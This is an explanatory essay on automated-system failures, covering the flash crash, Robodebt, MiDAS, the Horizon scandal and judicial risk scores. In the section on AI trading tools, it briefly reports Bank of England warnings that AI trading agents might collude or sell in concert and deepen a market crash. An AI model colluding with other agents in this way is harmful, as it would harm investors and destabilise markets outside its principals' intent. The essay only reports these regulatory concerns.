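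Another disagreement concerns the role of high-frequency traders. Kirilenko and colleagues wrote in a December 2010 draft that these traders' selling appeared to have made the fall worse. By 2014, they had revised the abstract to say that the traders had not caused the crash but had contributed to it. In the 2017 version, they emphasise that the traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. These claims are compatible, since a trader who follows the same rule every day can do harm on a day when there are few other buyers.

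This research agrees with the official report but does not independently support it. Two of the four researchers had been CFTC employees, and the other two had been contractors there. The report also relied partly on an early version of their analysis.

In 2015 the US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, or misleading other traders with orders he intended to cancel. He later pleaded guilty to spoofing, but that does not establish that he caused the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, examined every recorded order for the E-mini at intervals of a thousandth of a second. They found that orders far from the current price, as Sarao's were, had almost no effect on later prices. They think it highly unlikely that he caused the crash, and they find the official explanation consistent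 with the data.

Aldrich and colleagues are less sure that the five-second pause caused the recovery. Reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 had been arriving later and later, so traders were seeing old prices. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports were labelled as late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. Traders may have returned because they could again tell which prices were current. The researchers call this finding preliminary and say the pause may have been necessary for the recovery but not sufficient.

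The official explanation still seems the most likely, but researchers cannot test it directly because they cannot rerun that afternoon without the sell program and do not have the code of the other programs that were trading. In the statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit."

### Which controls would have helped

Regulators and exchanges rely on three main kinds of control. Pre-trade limits make a broker's computer reject an order that is too large, duplicates another or would exceed the firm's capital limit. Price bands prevent trades too far from a recent average price. Trading halts, also called circuit breakers, pause all trading after a large price move.

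| Control | Knight Capital, 2012 | Flash crash, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limits | Could have stopped the orders within seconds | Probably little help, since the seller meant to sell that amount |
| Price bands | Could have limited the largest price moves, but not the number of orders | Would have prevented sales at one cent |
| Trading halts | Could have given staff time, but the fault would still have been there afterwards | A halt came just before futures prices recovered |

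The SEC adopted the market access rule, its rule on pre-trade limits, in November 2010 and required brokers to comply fully by the end of November 2011. Knight's accident happened eight months later. Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm met the rule, but its review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. It did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

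In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case the SEC (2013) brought under the rule. The case shows that a firm can be subject to such a rule and still lack working controls. It is little evidence of how well automatic limits work at firms that did install them, because blocked orders rarely become news. To judge that, a regulator would need records of the orders the limits blocked, including the legitimate ones.

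Within weeks of the flash crash, the SEC's chair testified that the agency was working with exchanges on trading pauses for individual stocks whose prices moved too far. Price bands for American shares, which followed a few years later, would have prevented the strangest trades of 2010, such as the sale of Accenture shares for a cent.

The evidence that halts stop a fall is weaker, because the 2010 pause is a single case with a rival explanation. Halts should help most when prices fall because buyers have briefly disappeared, and least when prices fall because of bad news. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, market-wide halts paused American stock trading on four days, and on some of those days prices fell further afterwards. Those falls don't show that the halts failed, since prices had good reason to fall. Whether more buyers are present when trading resumes is a better test of a halt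 than whether prices recover.

### AI trading tools that sell together

In 2010 one very large order overwhelmed the buyers. Many small orders can do the same if traders decide to sell at the same moment. Suppose 100 trading programs each place a buy or sell order of varying size, which is zero on average and has a standard deviation of 1. If the programs decide independently, the standard deviation of their combined order is 10. If each pair has a correlation of 0.2, it is

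√(100 × (1 + 99 × 0.2)) ≈ 46.

Suppose the rest of the market can absorb net sales of 30. If the combined order follows a normal distribution, independent programs exceed that amount about once in 740 periods, while the correlated programs exceed it about once in four. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how programs that are only slightly alike can often sell more than the market can absorb. A firm that tested only its own program would see no difference between the two cases.

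The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus*, published in April 2025, suggests that more advanced AI trading strategies could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike under stress, which would amplify a shock. The Bank also expects that AI could make markets more efficient.

The Bank has since become more worried about AI agents, which take actions through software tools over many steps. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) reports that the committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, expected AI risks to increase, "potentially rapidly." The committee asked for more work on agents in payments and financial markets.

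A parliamentary committee accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. The Bank rejected this in a letter published in April, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). It said it was running simulations to see whether AI agents would sell together and deepen a market fall. Constantin's *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026) reports that in June Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, said such agents might require new rules.

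Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, is more cautious about regulating. In The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns*, he says that understanding, testing and "credible points of intervention" must come before regulation. The article also reports that AI companies' shares fell in July 2026. The Bank said investors had amplified the fall by unwinding stretched positions and reducing their debts. Traders can therefore deepen a fall by selling together, whether or not AI makes their decisions.

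In October, the Bank of England was considering a stress test of AI's effect on finance (Claims Journal, *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector*, 2026). Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading agents might collude and might threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). In November, the committee assessed what could happen when many agents respond to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

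These are forecasts, and the Bank's simulations will depend heavily on how alike it assumes the agents to be. Better tools might also reduce the danger, since an agent that recognises an absurdly low price could buy while others sell. But it would need enough money to affect the price and permission to keep buying as prices fell. The high-frequency traders of 2010 kept to their usual pattern and still could not absorb the selling, so a stress test that looks only for unusual behaviour could miss the problem. The test should also measure how much selling the remaining buyers can absorb and how long each firm needs to disconnect its own agents, since Knight's staff had no clear instructions on when to disconnect the router.

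## Robodebt: automated debt notices in Australia

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that compared tax records with welfare records and charged people for supposed overpayments. It began with pilots in 2015 and, until November 2019, relied on a calculation simple enough to do on paper. The government had about four years to stop the scheme, far longer than the 45 minutes Knight Capital's staff had to find their fault.

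Two departments shared responsibility for Robodebt. The Department of Human Services (DHS) paid benefits through an agency called Centrelink, and the Department of Social Services (DSS) handled welfare policy and law. Catherine Holmes, a former judge, led the Robodebt Royal Commission, the public inquiry that produced the *Report* (2023). The account below mostly follows the long extracts from that report in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a law blog post.

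### How averaging created false debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but employers give the tax office a total for a longer period, often the whole financial year. DHS's computers compared that total with the income the person had declared. If the two differed, DHS sent a letter telling the person to go online and explain. If the person didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference or agreed with the employer's figure, the computers spread the employer's total evenly over the fortnights in the period. If the person had received more benefit in a fortnight than this average income allowed, the computers added the excess to the person's debt.

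Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the next 13 on benefit with no earnings. She reports all of this correctly. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by half of any income above A$100, each of her 13 payments now looks too high by

0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$450.

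The system claims A$5,850, and the 10% penalty that DHS added to debts would bring this to A$6,435. She owes nothing.

If she works *n* fortnights of the year at the same pay and spends the rest on benefit, the false debt is

(26 − *n*) × 0.5 × (2,000*n*/26 − 100).

Four fortnights of work would produce a false debt of about A$2,285, and the amount peaks when she works about half the year. The formula doesn't cap the debt at the benefit paid. Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. It is least accurate for people who move between work and benefits, who are also the most likely to have both a tax record and a welfare record in the same year.

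The Department of Human Services (DHS) had evidence before the launch that income averaging produced errors. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Government Debt Collection After Robodebt*, pilot tests found errors in 95% of cases, and most of the errors overstated the debt.

### What changed when staff stopped checking

DHS had matched tax and welfare records for years. Each year, staff picked the roughly 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file and contacted the recipient. If that didn't settle the matter, the officer could require the employer to supply details. Parliament of Australia's *Data matching* describes officers finding out when people had earned the money. Officers sometimes averaged income, often after the recipient had agreed that the average matched their actual earnings.

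Under Robodebt, the employer's total counted as evidence of a debt unless the recipient disproved it. This reversed the burden of proof and placed it on the person less able to meet it. DHS had legal powers to get records from employers, while recipients could only ask for them, sometimes from a firm that had closed or a boss they had fallen out with. The scheme went back about five years, although DHS's website had told people to keep payslips for six months.

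Many people did not know they had anything to disprove. DHS wrote to old addresses, or to online accounts that former recipients no longer opened. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact, and at that rate about 12,000 of every 20,000 letters could be expected to end in averaging by default. Others logged on and confirmed the annual figure because it was correct, but nobody had warned them that the system would then average it. By 27 January 2017 averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online system.

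The designers left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online. Debt notices didn't explain how the debts were calculated. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" when the online system calculated debts and notified people of them. DHS had mostly removed the reviewers, so automation bias among them was not the main problem.

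DHS also began sending far more letters. From September 2016 it sent 20,000 a week, about the number of files it had previously checked in a year. It planned 866,857 reviews for the first three tax years alone and expected them to save A$1.1 billion, or about A$1,270 per review. Holmes doubted the reasoning behind such figures, because staff had already examined the most promising files from those years and had probably recovered most of the money, and a discrepancy in the rest didn't necessarily mean an overpayment.

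Some of the early problems were common ones for new software. The system sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, or counted the same job twice because the employer's name was recorded in two different ways. Nobody had tested the screens with recipients. The last part of the limited release covered about 1,000 people, and DHS then moved to full volume without properly evaluating the pilots. A slower staged rollout could have caught these faults, but income averaging would have produced false debts even if the software had worked.

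Because the policy itself was unlawful, it is unclear how much of the harm came from automation. DHS had already used the tax figures in much the same way in a manual version of the scheme in 2015, so the rule predated automation. But at the old rate of 20,000 files a year, staff would have needed 43 years to process the first 866,857 cases. They would also have been talking to recipients, and some staff would surely have noticed that the debts were wrong.

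### Who doubted that it was lawful

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS) objected before the scheme existed. In February 2015, Department of Human Services officials sent ministers a minute reporting DSS's view that the law would have to change. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, signed it on 20 February and agreed that the departments should work on that change.

By 3 March the draft proposal for Cabinet said that no legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely claimed that DHS would keep assessing income as before. Holmes did not find it credible that anyone closely involved thought the plan had fundamentally changed in those two weeks.

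SBS, an Australian broadcaster, reported that she told one of the commission's hearings that DSS had legal advice on data matching and had not given it to DHS. DSS may not have shared the document itself, but DHS's minute shows that DHS officials knew its conclusion.

| When | Who advised | What they concluded | What officials did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | DSS's in-house lawyers | The law required actual fortnightly income, so averaging might not comply | Left averaging out of the Cabinet proposal |
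| Early 2017 | A DSS in-house lawyer | DHS could use averaging "as a last resort" (the advice cited no statute or case) | Gave the advice to the ombudsman |
| August 2018 | Clayton Utz, a law firm, in a draft | The law did not permit averaging of this kind | Never had the draft finalised |
| March 2019 | Government solicitors | Averaging could not establish the debt of a woman with uneven earnings | Reduced her debt to nil and sought more advice |
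| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General | Averaged tax data could not prove a debt without evidence of steady earnings | Settled the next court case and ended the practice |

The public backlash came within about three months of the full launch. In December 2016 and January 2017, newspapers and social media were full of stories about people with demonstrably wrong debts, and there was a report of a young man's suicide. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community organisations, wrote to the minister to explain the effects of averaging. Holmes thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised Robodebt at that point. Ministers instead attacked the critics and insisted the system had not changed.

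Managers at the Department of Human Services (DHS) could still defend Robodebt in public. Kathryn Campbell, the department's head, told a Senate inquiry that repayments were low mainly because people were paying in instalments, according to SBS's *$24m of $300m Centrelink debts collected*. The department had raised more than 133,000 debts in the second half of 2016 and counted them as money owed.

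### How the outside checks failed

Acting Commonwealth Ombudsman Richard Glenn, whose office investigates complaints about government, began looking into the scheme on his own initiative. DSS sent him the favourable 2017 advice and handed over the 2014 advice only when he pressed for it. Senior officials explained the contradiction between the two by telling him that DHS had since changed the process to let people correct the tax data, but this had been part of the plan from the start.

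DHS employees contributed heavily to the ombudsman's report, Glenn (2017), which appeared that April. The report criticised many technical faults but concluded that the system raised accurate debts on the information available, and it did not question whether averaging had legal authority. The investigation could have stopped Robodebt, but it ended up protecting the scheme because ministers and officials cited the report for years as proof that Robodebt was lawful.

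Recipients could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Some tribunal members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. DHS followed their orders in each case but ignored their reasoning in others. It disagreed with these rulings but did not appeal them, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at this level. As a result, one recipient's successful appeal did not help others with the same problem.

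Two women then went to the Federal Court, where a judgment would have been public and binding. DHS ended the first case, Masterton, by recalculating the debt as zero. It settled the second, Amato, with a court declaration that averaged tax income could not establish that a debt existed. On 19 November 2019, shortly before that settlement became formal, the government announced it would stop raising debts on averaged income alone.

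Holmes's chronology is well supported because she had the departments' emails and drafts. Her conclusions about what particular people knew are more open to question, and Morrison disputes them. The reasons officials were slow to stop the scheme are fairly easy to infer. The 2015 budget had counted on savings of A$1.7 billion over five years from the package that contained Robodebt. A law to permit income averaging would have had to change people's entitlements retrospectively, and the government would have had to defend that in Parliament.

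### Refunds, compensation and blame

In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose part of a class action over the debts. The government then agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and to cancel debts totalling A$1.751 billion. The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* puts the number of people affected by the scheme at more than 440,000.

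The victims' lawyers reopened the settlement after the royal commission, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. The deal needed the court's approval, according to iTnews' *Gov offers another $475m compensation for Robodebt victims*. The Independent gives a total of about A$2.4 billion, but nearly three quarters of that is debts the government cancelled or refunded. Compensation for harm comes to A$587 million, a figure that doesn't show how much any one person was harmed. Felicity de Somerville told Michael West Media that Centrelink had taken A$11,500 from her bank account without warning in 2017 (*‘Grossly disappointing’*, 2026).

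The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. It said it was unlikely to find significant new evidence, according to IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals*. It opened an investigation in April 2025.

On 11 March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission announced that two of the six people it investigated had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (*NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals*, 2026). Mark Withnell, a senior DHS official, had intentionally misled DSS officers while they were preparing the 2015 Cabinet submission. Serena Wilson, a senior DSS official, had intentionally misled the ombudsman in 2017. The investigators cleared the other four, including Morrison and Campbell.

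Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face prosecution as a result. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* explains that key admissions made to investigators are inadmissible in a criminal trial, and that the remaining evidence could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the investigators blamed departmental shortcomings for Morrison's failure to realise that the advice he received was misleading. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, says this clears him of the royal commission's allegation that he misled Cabinet. The investigators were deciding whether six people had acted corruptly, which is a narrower question than whether a minister should have asked why the need for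 new legislation had disappeared in two weeks.

Investigators have established much of what happened, and taxpayers have paid for it, but no official has faced a criminal penalty. If this is a responsibility gap, it did not come from the complexity of the computer system, because the rule was simple and the people who hid its legal problem left written records.

### Australian law reform to late 2026

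The royal commission asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. It said people should have a clear way to seek review, departments should explain in plain language how their systems work, and outside experts should have access to the rules and algorithms. It also proposed a body to monitor and audit the systems.

The Australian Government accepted, at least in principle, all 56 recommendations that it counted in the report, but it has been slow to develop the framework. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a public consultation that closed in January 2025. In July 2026 the government again assigned the framework's development to the attorney-general, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

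In September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill to carry out both recommendations (details in The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*). Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026) says the government was unlikely to support the bill while preparing its own safeguards. On 5 November the bill was still before the House and the government had not said when it would publish a draft, according to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, a report from a Vietnamese news agency.

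The same article describes *Computer Says No*, a report by the Centre for Public Integrity, an Australian research organisation. The centre says that a tool that sets the level of home care for older people often underestimates what they need, and that the assessors who meet them may not correct its results.

A narrower reform takes effect on 10 December 2026 and requires privacy policies to include key details about the use of automated decisions, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Automated Decision Making* (2025) explains.

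Disclosure of this kind would probably not have stopped Robodebt. Recipients already had a right of review, and some won. The less prominent recommendations seem better aimed at what went wrong. Holmes wanted the tribunal to publish significant decisions on welfare law, and proposals to Cabinet to include any legal advice on whether legislation was needed. She also wanted DSS to have draft legal advice finalised within three months, or to record why it had not been. The anti-corruption commission says the government has carried out her recommendations on the budget process and on dealing with the ombudsman.

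Terry Carney is a former tribunal member whose criticism of averaging helped prompt the 2018 draft advice. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, he argues that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the more powerful structural causes of such schemes.

### Michigan's MiDAS and the finding of fraud

The US state of Michigan had already made a similar mistake with unemployment benefits. In October 2013 its Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which compared claims with employers' records. In some cases the software spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly across the quarter, including weeks when the person had no job.

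When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent a short questionnaire, often to an online account that the person had stopped using after finding work. Someone who did not answer within ten days, or who chose the wrong answer, could receive a finding of fraud without a staff member reading the file. Under Robodebt, the government usually accused people of owing money rather than of lying. The MiDAS penalty could be four times the disputed benefit, and the state collected it from wages and tax refunds.

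The agency stopped letting the computer make these findings alone in 2015 and then reviewed the old ones. Its first results, for 22,427 fully automatic findings, showed that 93% were wrong. The larger review it finished in 2017 gives a more useful comparison:

| How the agency had found fraud | Findings reviewed | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer with some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

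The error rate was about half as high when staff were involved, which is some evidence that the missing checks mattered. But the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and staff may have handled the clearer ones. An error rate of 44% is also far too high for accusations of fraud. When the computer has already marked a file as suspicious and the claimant hasn't replied, a caseworker has little in the file to show that the suspicion is wrong.

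These percentages refer to fraud findings. Some of the people the agency cleared of fraud had still been overpaid through an honest mistake. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to pay US$20 million to settle the case.

### Horizon and the presumption that the computer was right

From 1999, the British Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system built by the company that became part of Fujitsu, in thousands of local branches. Most branches were run by subpostmasters, self-employed people whose contracts made them responsible for missing money. The Post Office did not use Horizon to decide whether anyone had committed a crime. But when the system showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster, and often brought its own prosecution for theft or false accounting.

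Bugs in Horizon caused some of these shortfalls. The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* reports that courts convicted about 1,000 people during the period the public inquiry examined. Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge leading the inquiry, found that a number of senior people at the Post Office knew the first version of the system could make errors. He also found a real possibility that Horizon contributed to the suicides of 13 people.

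English law made these cases harder to defend. Until 2000 the prosecution had to show that a computer was working properly before it could use the computer's records as evidence. Parliament repealed that rule, partly because it had become impractical for complex systems. Courts then presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't.

Subpostmasters needed evidence of a fault to challenge the presumption, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error records. Robodebt recipients had a similar difficulty with their old pay records. In both cases, the law or the procedure required individuals to disprove a figure when a large organisation had better access to the evidence.

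As with Patriot's classifications, overall accuracy matters less than how often the particular result at issue is wrong. The presumption may sound reasonable because most computer records are correct, but many reported shortfalls could still be false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 branches balance their accounts every month and the software creates a false shortfall in one of every 2,000 monthly accounts. That makes 60 false shortfalls a year. If 60 subpostmasters steal in the same year, half of those with shortfalls are innocent, although the software was right 99.95% of the time.

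Subpostmasters won a High Court judgment in 2019 that Horizon's faults could cause shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament took the unusual step of quashing convictions by statute. The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026) reports that the law quashed 611 convictions. By the end of January 2026, the main compensation schemes had paid about £1.44 billion, but 1,528 people were still waiting for an offer.

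In July 2025, Williams published the first volume of his final report, which covers the effects on victims and the compensation schemes. The later, more substantial part, which may say who was to blame, had not appeared by the end of that year, according to Computer Weekly's *Top 10 Post Office scandal stories of 2025* (2025). The Cabinet Office's *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026) links to a public dashboard tracking the inquiry's recommendations, which officials last updated on 13 October 2026.

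Criminal accountability is further away. By May 2026, police had interviewed 13 of their 53 people of interest and hoped to send files to prosecutors by early 2028. Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reports a police warning that this could take up to five years longer unless they nearly double their team of 111 investigators.

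The Ministry of Justice sought evidence on the presumption from January to April 2025, and the presumption was still in force when the exercise closed. It is unclear whether ministers have since settled on a replacement. Going back to the old rule would make prosecutions harder, because prosecutors might have to prove the reliability of every phone and email server in a case. Some lawyers and computer scientists have proposed a compromise in which the side relying on the software first discloses its known bugs and error logs, and has to prove reliability only if those records give reason for doubt. In the Horizon cases, this would have put the burden on the organisations that had the records.

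## Risk scores in courts and child protection: when officials ignore the tool

Many American judges receive risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime, and then decide much as they did before. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of the research, concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. By contrast, Australian officials treated an averaged income as proof of a debt, and English courts presumed that Horizon's accounts were right.

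Whether this is good news depends on who is right when the judge and the score disagree, which is surprisingly hard to find out.

### What the judge sees

After an arrest, a judge has a few minutes to decide whether the defendant can go home until trial or must first pay bail. A defendant who can't pay stays in jail, although no court has convicted them. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man in Kentucky who faced drug, gun and traffic charges in 2018, could not pay $7,500 and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

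From March 2011 to July 2013, Kentucky used a simple pretrial risk score based on twelve yes-or-no questions, each worth a fixed number of points. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Judges learned the level but not the exact score.

A defendant scores 13 if he has another case pending (7 points), a past misdemeanour conviction (2), a history of drug abuse (2) and no verified local address (2). The judge hears that his risk is "moderate". If he also can't show that he has enough money to live on, he gets one more point and the judge hears "high".

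A risk score is only a prediction. To turn it into a recommendation, someone has to make a political rather than statistical choice about how much risk justifies requiring bail money.

### Kentucky's 2011 law

In the spring of 2011, about 90% of Kentucky defendants scored as low or moderate risk, but judges released only 32% of that group without money bail. In June, the legislature passed a law to reduce the cost of the state's jails. The law required judges to consider a defendant's risk level and recommended no money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk.

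Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared low- and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk ones, for whom the law recommended nothing. Lenient decisions in the low- and moderate-risk groups rose by about 50%, from 32% of cases to just under half. Judges therefore still set money bail in about half of the cases where the law advised against it.

The law introduced a recommendation and also required judges to consider the risk level, which some may have ignored before. To separate these effects, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. She compared the jump in bail decisions at that boundary before and after the law, and estimated that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases. After accounting for the increased use of the levels, she found that the recommendation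 itself raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants near the high-risk cut-off.

This is a large effect for advice that contained no new information about the defendant. Albright argues that the advice changed who takes the blame. A judge who releases someone dangerous may face press coverage, while nobody learns that a jailed defendant would have behaved. Once the legislature recommends release, it shares the blame for a bad outcome. This is nearly the reverse of a moral crumple zone, because the tool can shield the official from blame. Her data fit this theory but can't show what judges were thinking, and some may have thought they should do what the legislature asked.

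Megan Stevenson, a law professor, studied the same law in 2018 using records of more than a million criminal cases. She found a significant change in how judges set bail but only a small increase in the number of defendants released before trial. Releases may have risen so little because many of the defendants who no longer had to pay would have found the money anyway. Missed court dates and crimes before trial also increased. The changes in bail and releases both wore off as judges went back to their old habits.

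Researchers had hoped for much larger benefits than Kentucky saw. A 2018 simulation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues found that letting an algorithm decide whom to detain could cut crime by up to 24% without adding to the jail population. But the simulation assumed that the algorithm would replace judges, and Kentucky's tool only advised them.

### Virginia's judges and young offenders

Virginia introduced risk scores into sentencing in the early 2000s but left the final decision to judges. Officials wanted to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, and to allow longer sentences for high-risk sex offenders.

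In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared offenders just below and just above the risk-score cut-offs, who were nearly identical apart from the recommendation. Nonviolent offenders who barely qualified for an alternative to jail or prison were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those who narrowly missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Sex offenders just above their cut-off got sentences 34% longer than those just below it. Judges therefore did respond to the recommendations, but fewer than half of the nonviolent offenders recommended for an alternative received one.

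Total incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not change. Judges incarcerated people with low scores less and people with high scores more, which should have reduced crime if the scores contained information the judges didn't already have. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

One reason judges departed from the tool's recommendations was the defendant's age. Young people reoffend more, so they get high scores, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for mercy because a 19-year-old seems less to blame than a 40-year-old. The tool still raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points and their sentences by 12%, relative to older defendants. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the increases would have been 15 points and 53% if judges had followed every recommendation.

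These judges may have predicted risk well but also cared about something else. If so, earlier simulations wrongly treated some of their leniency as bad forecasting. The journal version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), finds that strict adherence to the tool would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young people. A legislature could reasonably prefer either strict adherence or judicial discretion, but it should understand this tradeoff when it decides.

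The scores may also have been of little use to judges. Even under ideal conditions, predictions explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. They could still sort many defendants into higher-risk and lower-risk groups, but perhaps no better than a judge who had read the file.

Sentences for sex offenders fell on average, contrary to the policy's aim, even though the new rules allowed only longer ones. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have given judges political cover to be lenient, as the recommendation may have done in Kentucky. Judges may also worry that relying on a score makes their court look less legitimate. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) examines this question using qualitative evidence from four large criminal courts.

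### Unequal overrides by race

An earlier draft of the Kentucky study, covering about 142,000 cases, compared the law's effects on Black and white defendants. Before the law, judges gave both groups lenient bail about 30% of the time. For defendants with low or moderate scores, the recommendation raised that rate by 17.5 percentage points if they were white and 9.4 points if they were Black. Across all defendants, the gap in lenient bail rates between the two groups was 9.3 points. If judges had followed every recommendation, the gap would still have been 3.3 points, because Black defendants had higher scores on average.

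Most of the extra gap came from judges who saw many Black defendants and followed the recommendation less often in general. When the analysis let each judge respond to the law differently, the gap shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that individual judges were overriding the advice because of a defendant's race. It is unclear why these judges followed the recommendation less often, partly because their counties also tended to be less rural. This pattern may explain why Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention once she accounted for regional trends. The introduction to the 2025 version leaves out the racial comparison, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

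Stevenson and Doleac found no statewide increase in racial disparities in Virginia, though they couldn't rule out a moderate one. Disparities did grow in the courts where the scores had the most influence. Black defendants had higher scores. Judges were also more likely to forgive a high score if the defendant was white, which tests of the algorithm alone would not have revealed.

### The randomized trial in Dane County

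Dane County, Wisconsin, ran an experiment in which judges received the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and criminal history, for a random selection of bail hearings. In Kentucky and Virginia, researchers had to find comparison groups afterwards because neither state decided at random who would get a score. In Dane County, a formula turned the score into a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets the defendant leave without depositing money.

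Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data from 1,891 cases. Their counts give these rates of cash bail:

| What the formula recommended | Judges who did not see the score | Judges who saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| All cases | 25% | 26% |

After seeing the formula's recommendation, judges moved slightly towards it, whether it was for or against cash bail, and the overall rate of cash bail barely changed. They still disagreed with the formula in about a quarter of cases.

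To judge whether decisions improved, the researchers considered two kinds of error. One was giving a signature bond to someone who then missed court or committed a crime. The other was requiring cash bail from someone who would have attended court and committed no crime without it. Nobody can observe the second kind, because it depends on what the defendant would have done on a signature bond.

Randomization gets around this. Let *B* be the share of defendants who would behave on a signature bond. Let *G* be the share who receive one and do behave, and *F* the share who receive one and don't. The error rate is

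*F* + (*B* − *G*).

Nobody knows *B*, but it should be about the same in both groups because people were assigned to them at random. It therefore cancels when we subtract one group's error rate from the other's. If, per thousand people, judges with the score give signature bonds to 10 more who behave and 10 fewer who don't, they make 20 fewer errors than judges without it.

The score did not significantly improve the judges' decisions. The county never used the score alone to decide a case, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate upper and lower limits for how it would have compared with the judges. On its own, the score tended to do worse, with significantly more errors for missed court dates and new violent crime. In particular, it would have led to cash bail for more people who would have behaved. A large language model also did worse than the judges.

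On this evidence, Dane County was better off because judges felt free to overrule the formula, provided both kinds of error count equally. A county that thinks one violent crime is as bad as ten unnecessary demands for cash might prefer the formula's recommendations, which called for cash bail in about 36% of cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the same trial, concluded that the recommendations may be too severe unless a county gives enough weight to missed hearings and new crimes. The problem could therefore be the threshold the county chose rather than the predictions. The earlier analysis also found hints that the score made judges more lenient with women at every level of risk and stricter with high-risk men.

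### A fault in Allegheny County

Some of the best evidence that officials can spot a wrong score comes from an accident involving a screening tool in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh. In 2016 the county gave the tool to the workers who answer calls about suspected child abuse or neglect and decide which reports the county should investigate. The tool used county records to score each case from 1 to 20 for long-term risk to the child. Workers needed a supervisor's approval to override the highest scores.

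A technical fault made the software miscalculate some of its inputs, so workers saw wrong scores for some families. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova later worked out the correct scores and found, in a 2020 study, that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's permission to override it.

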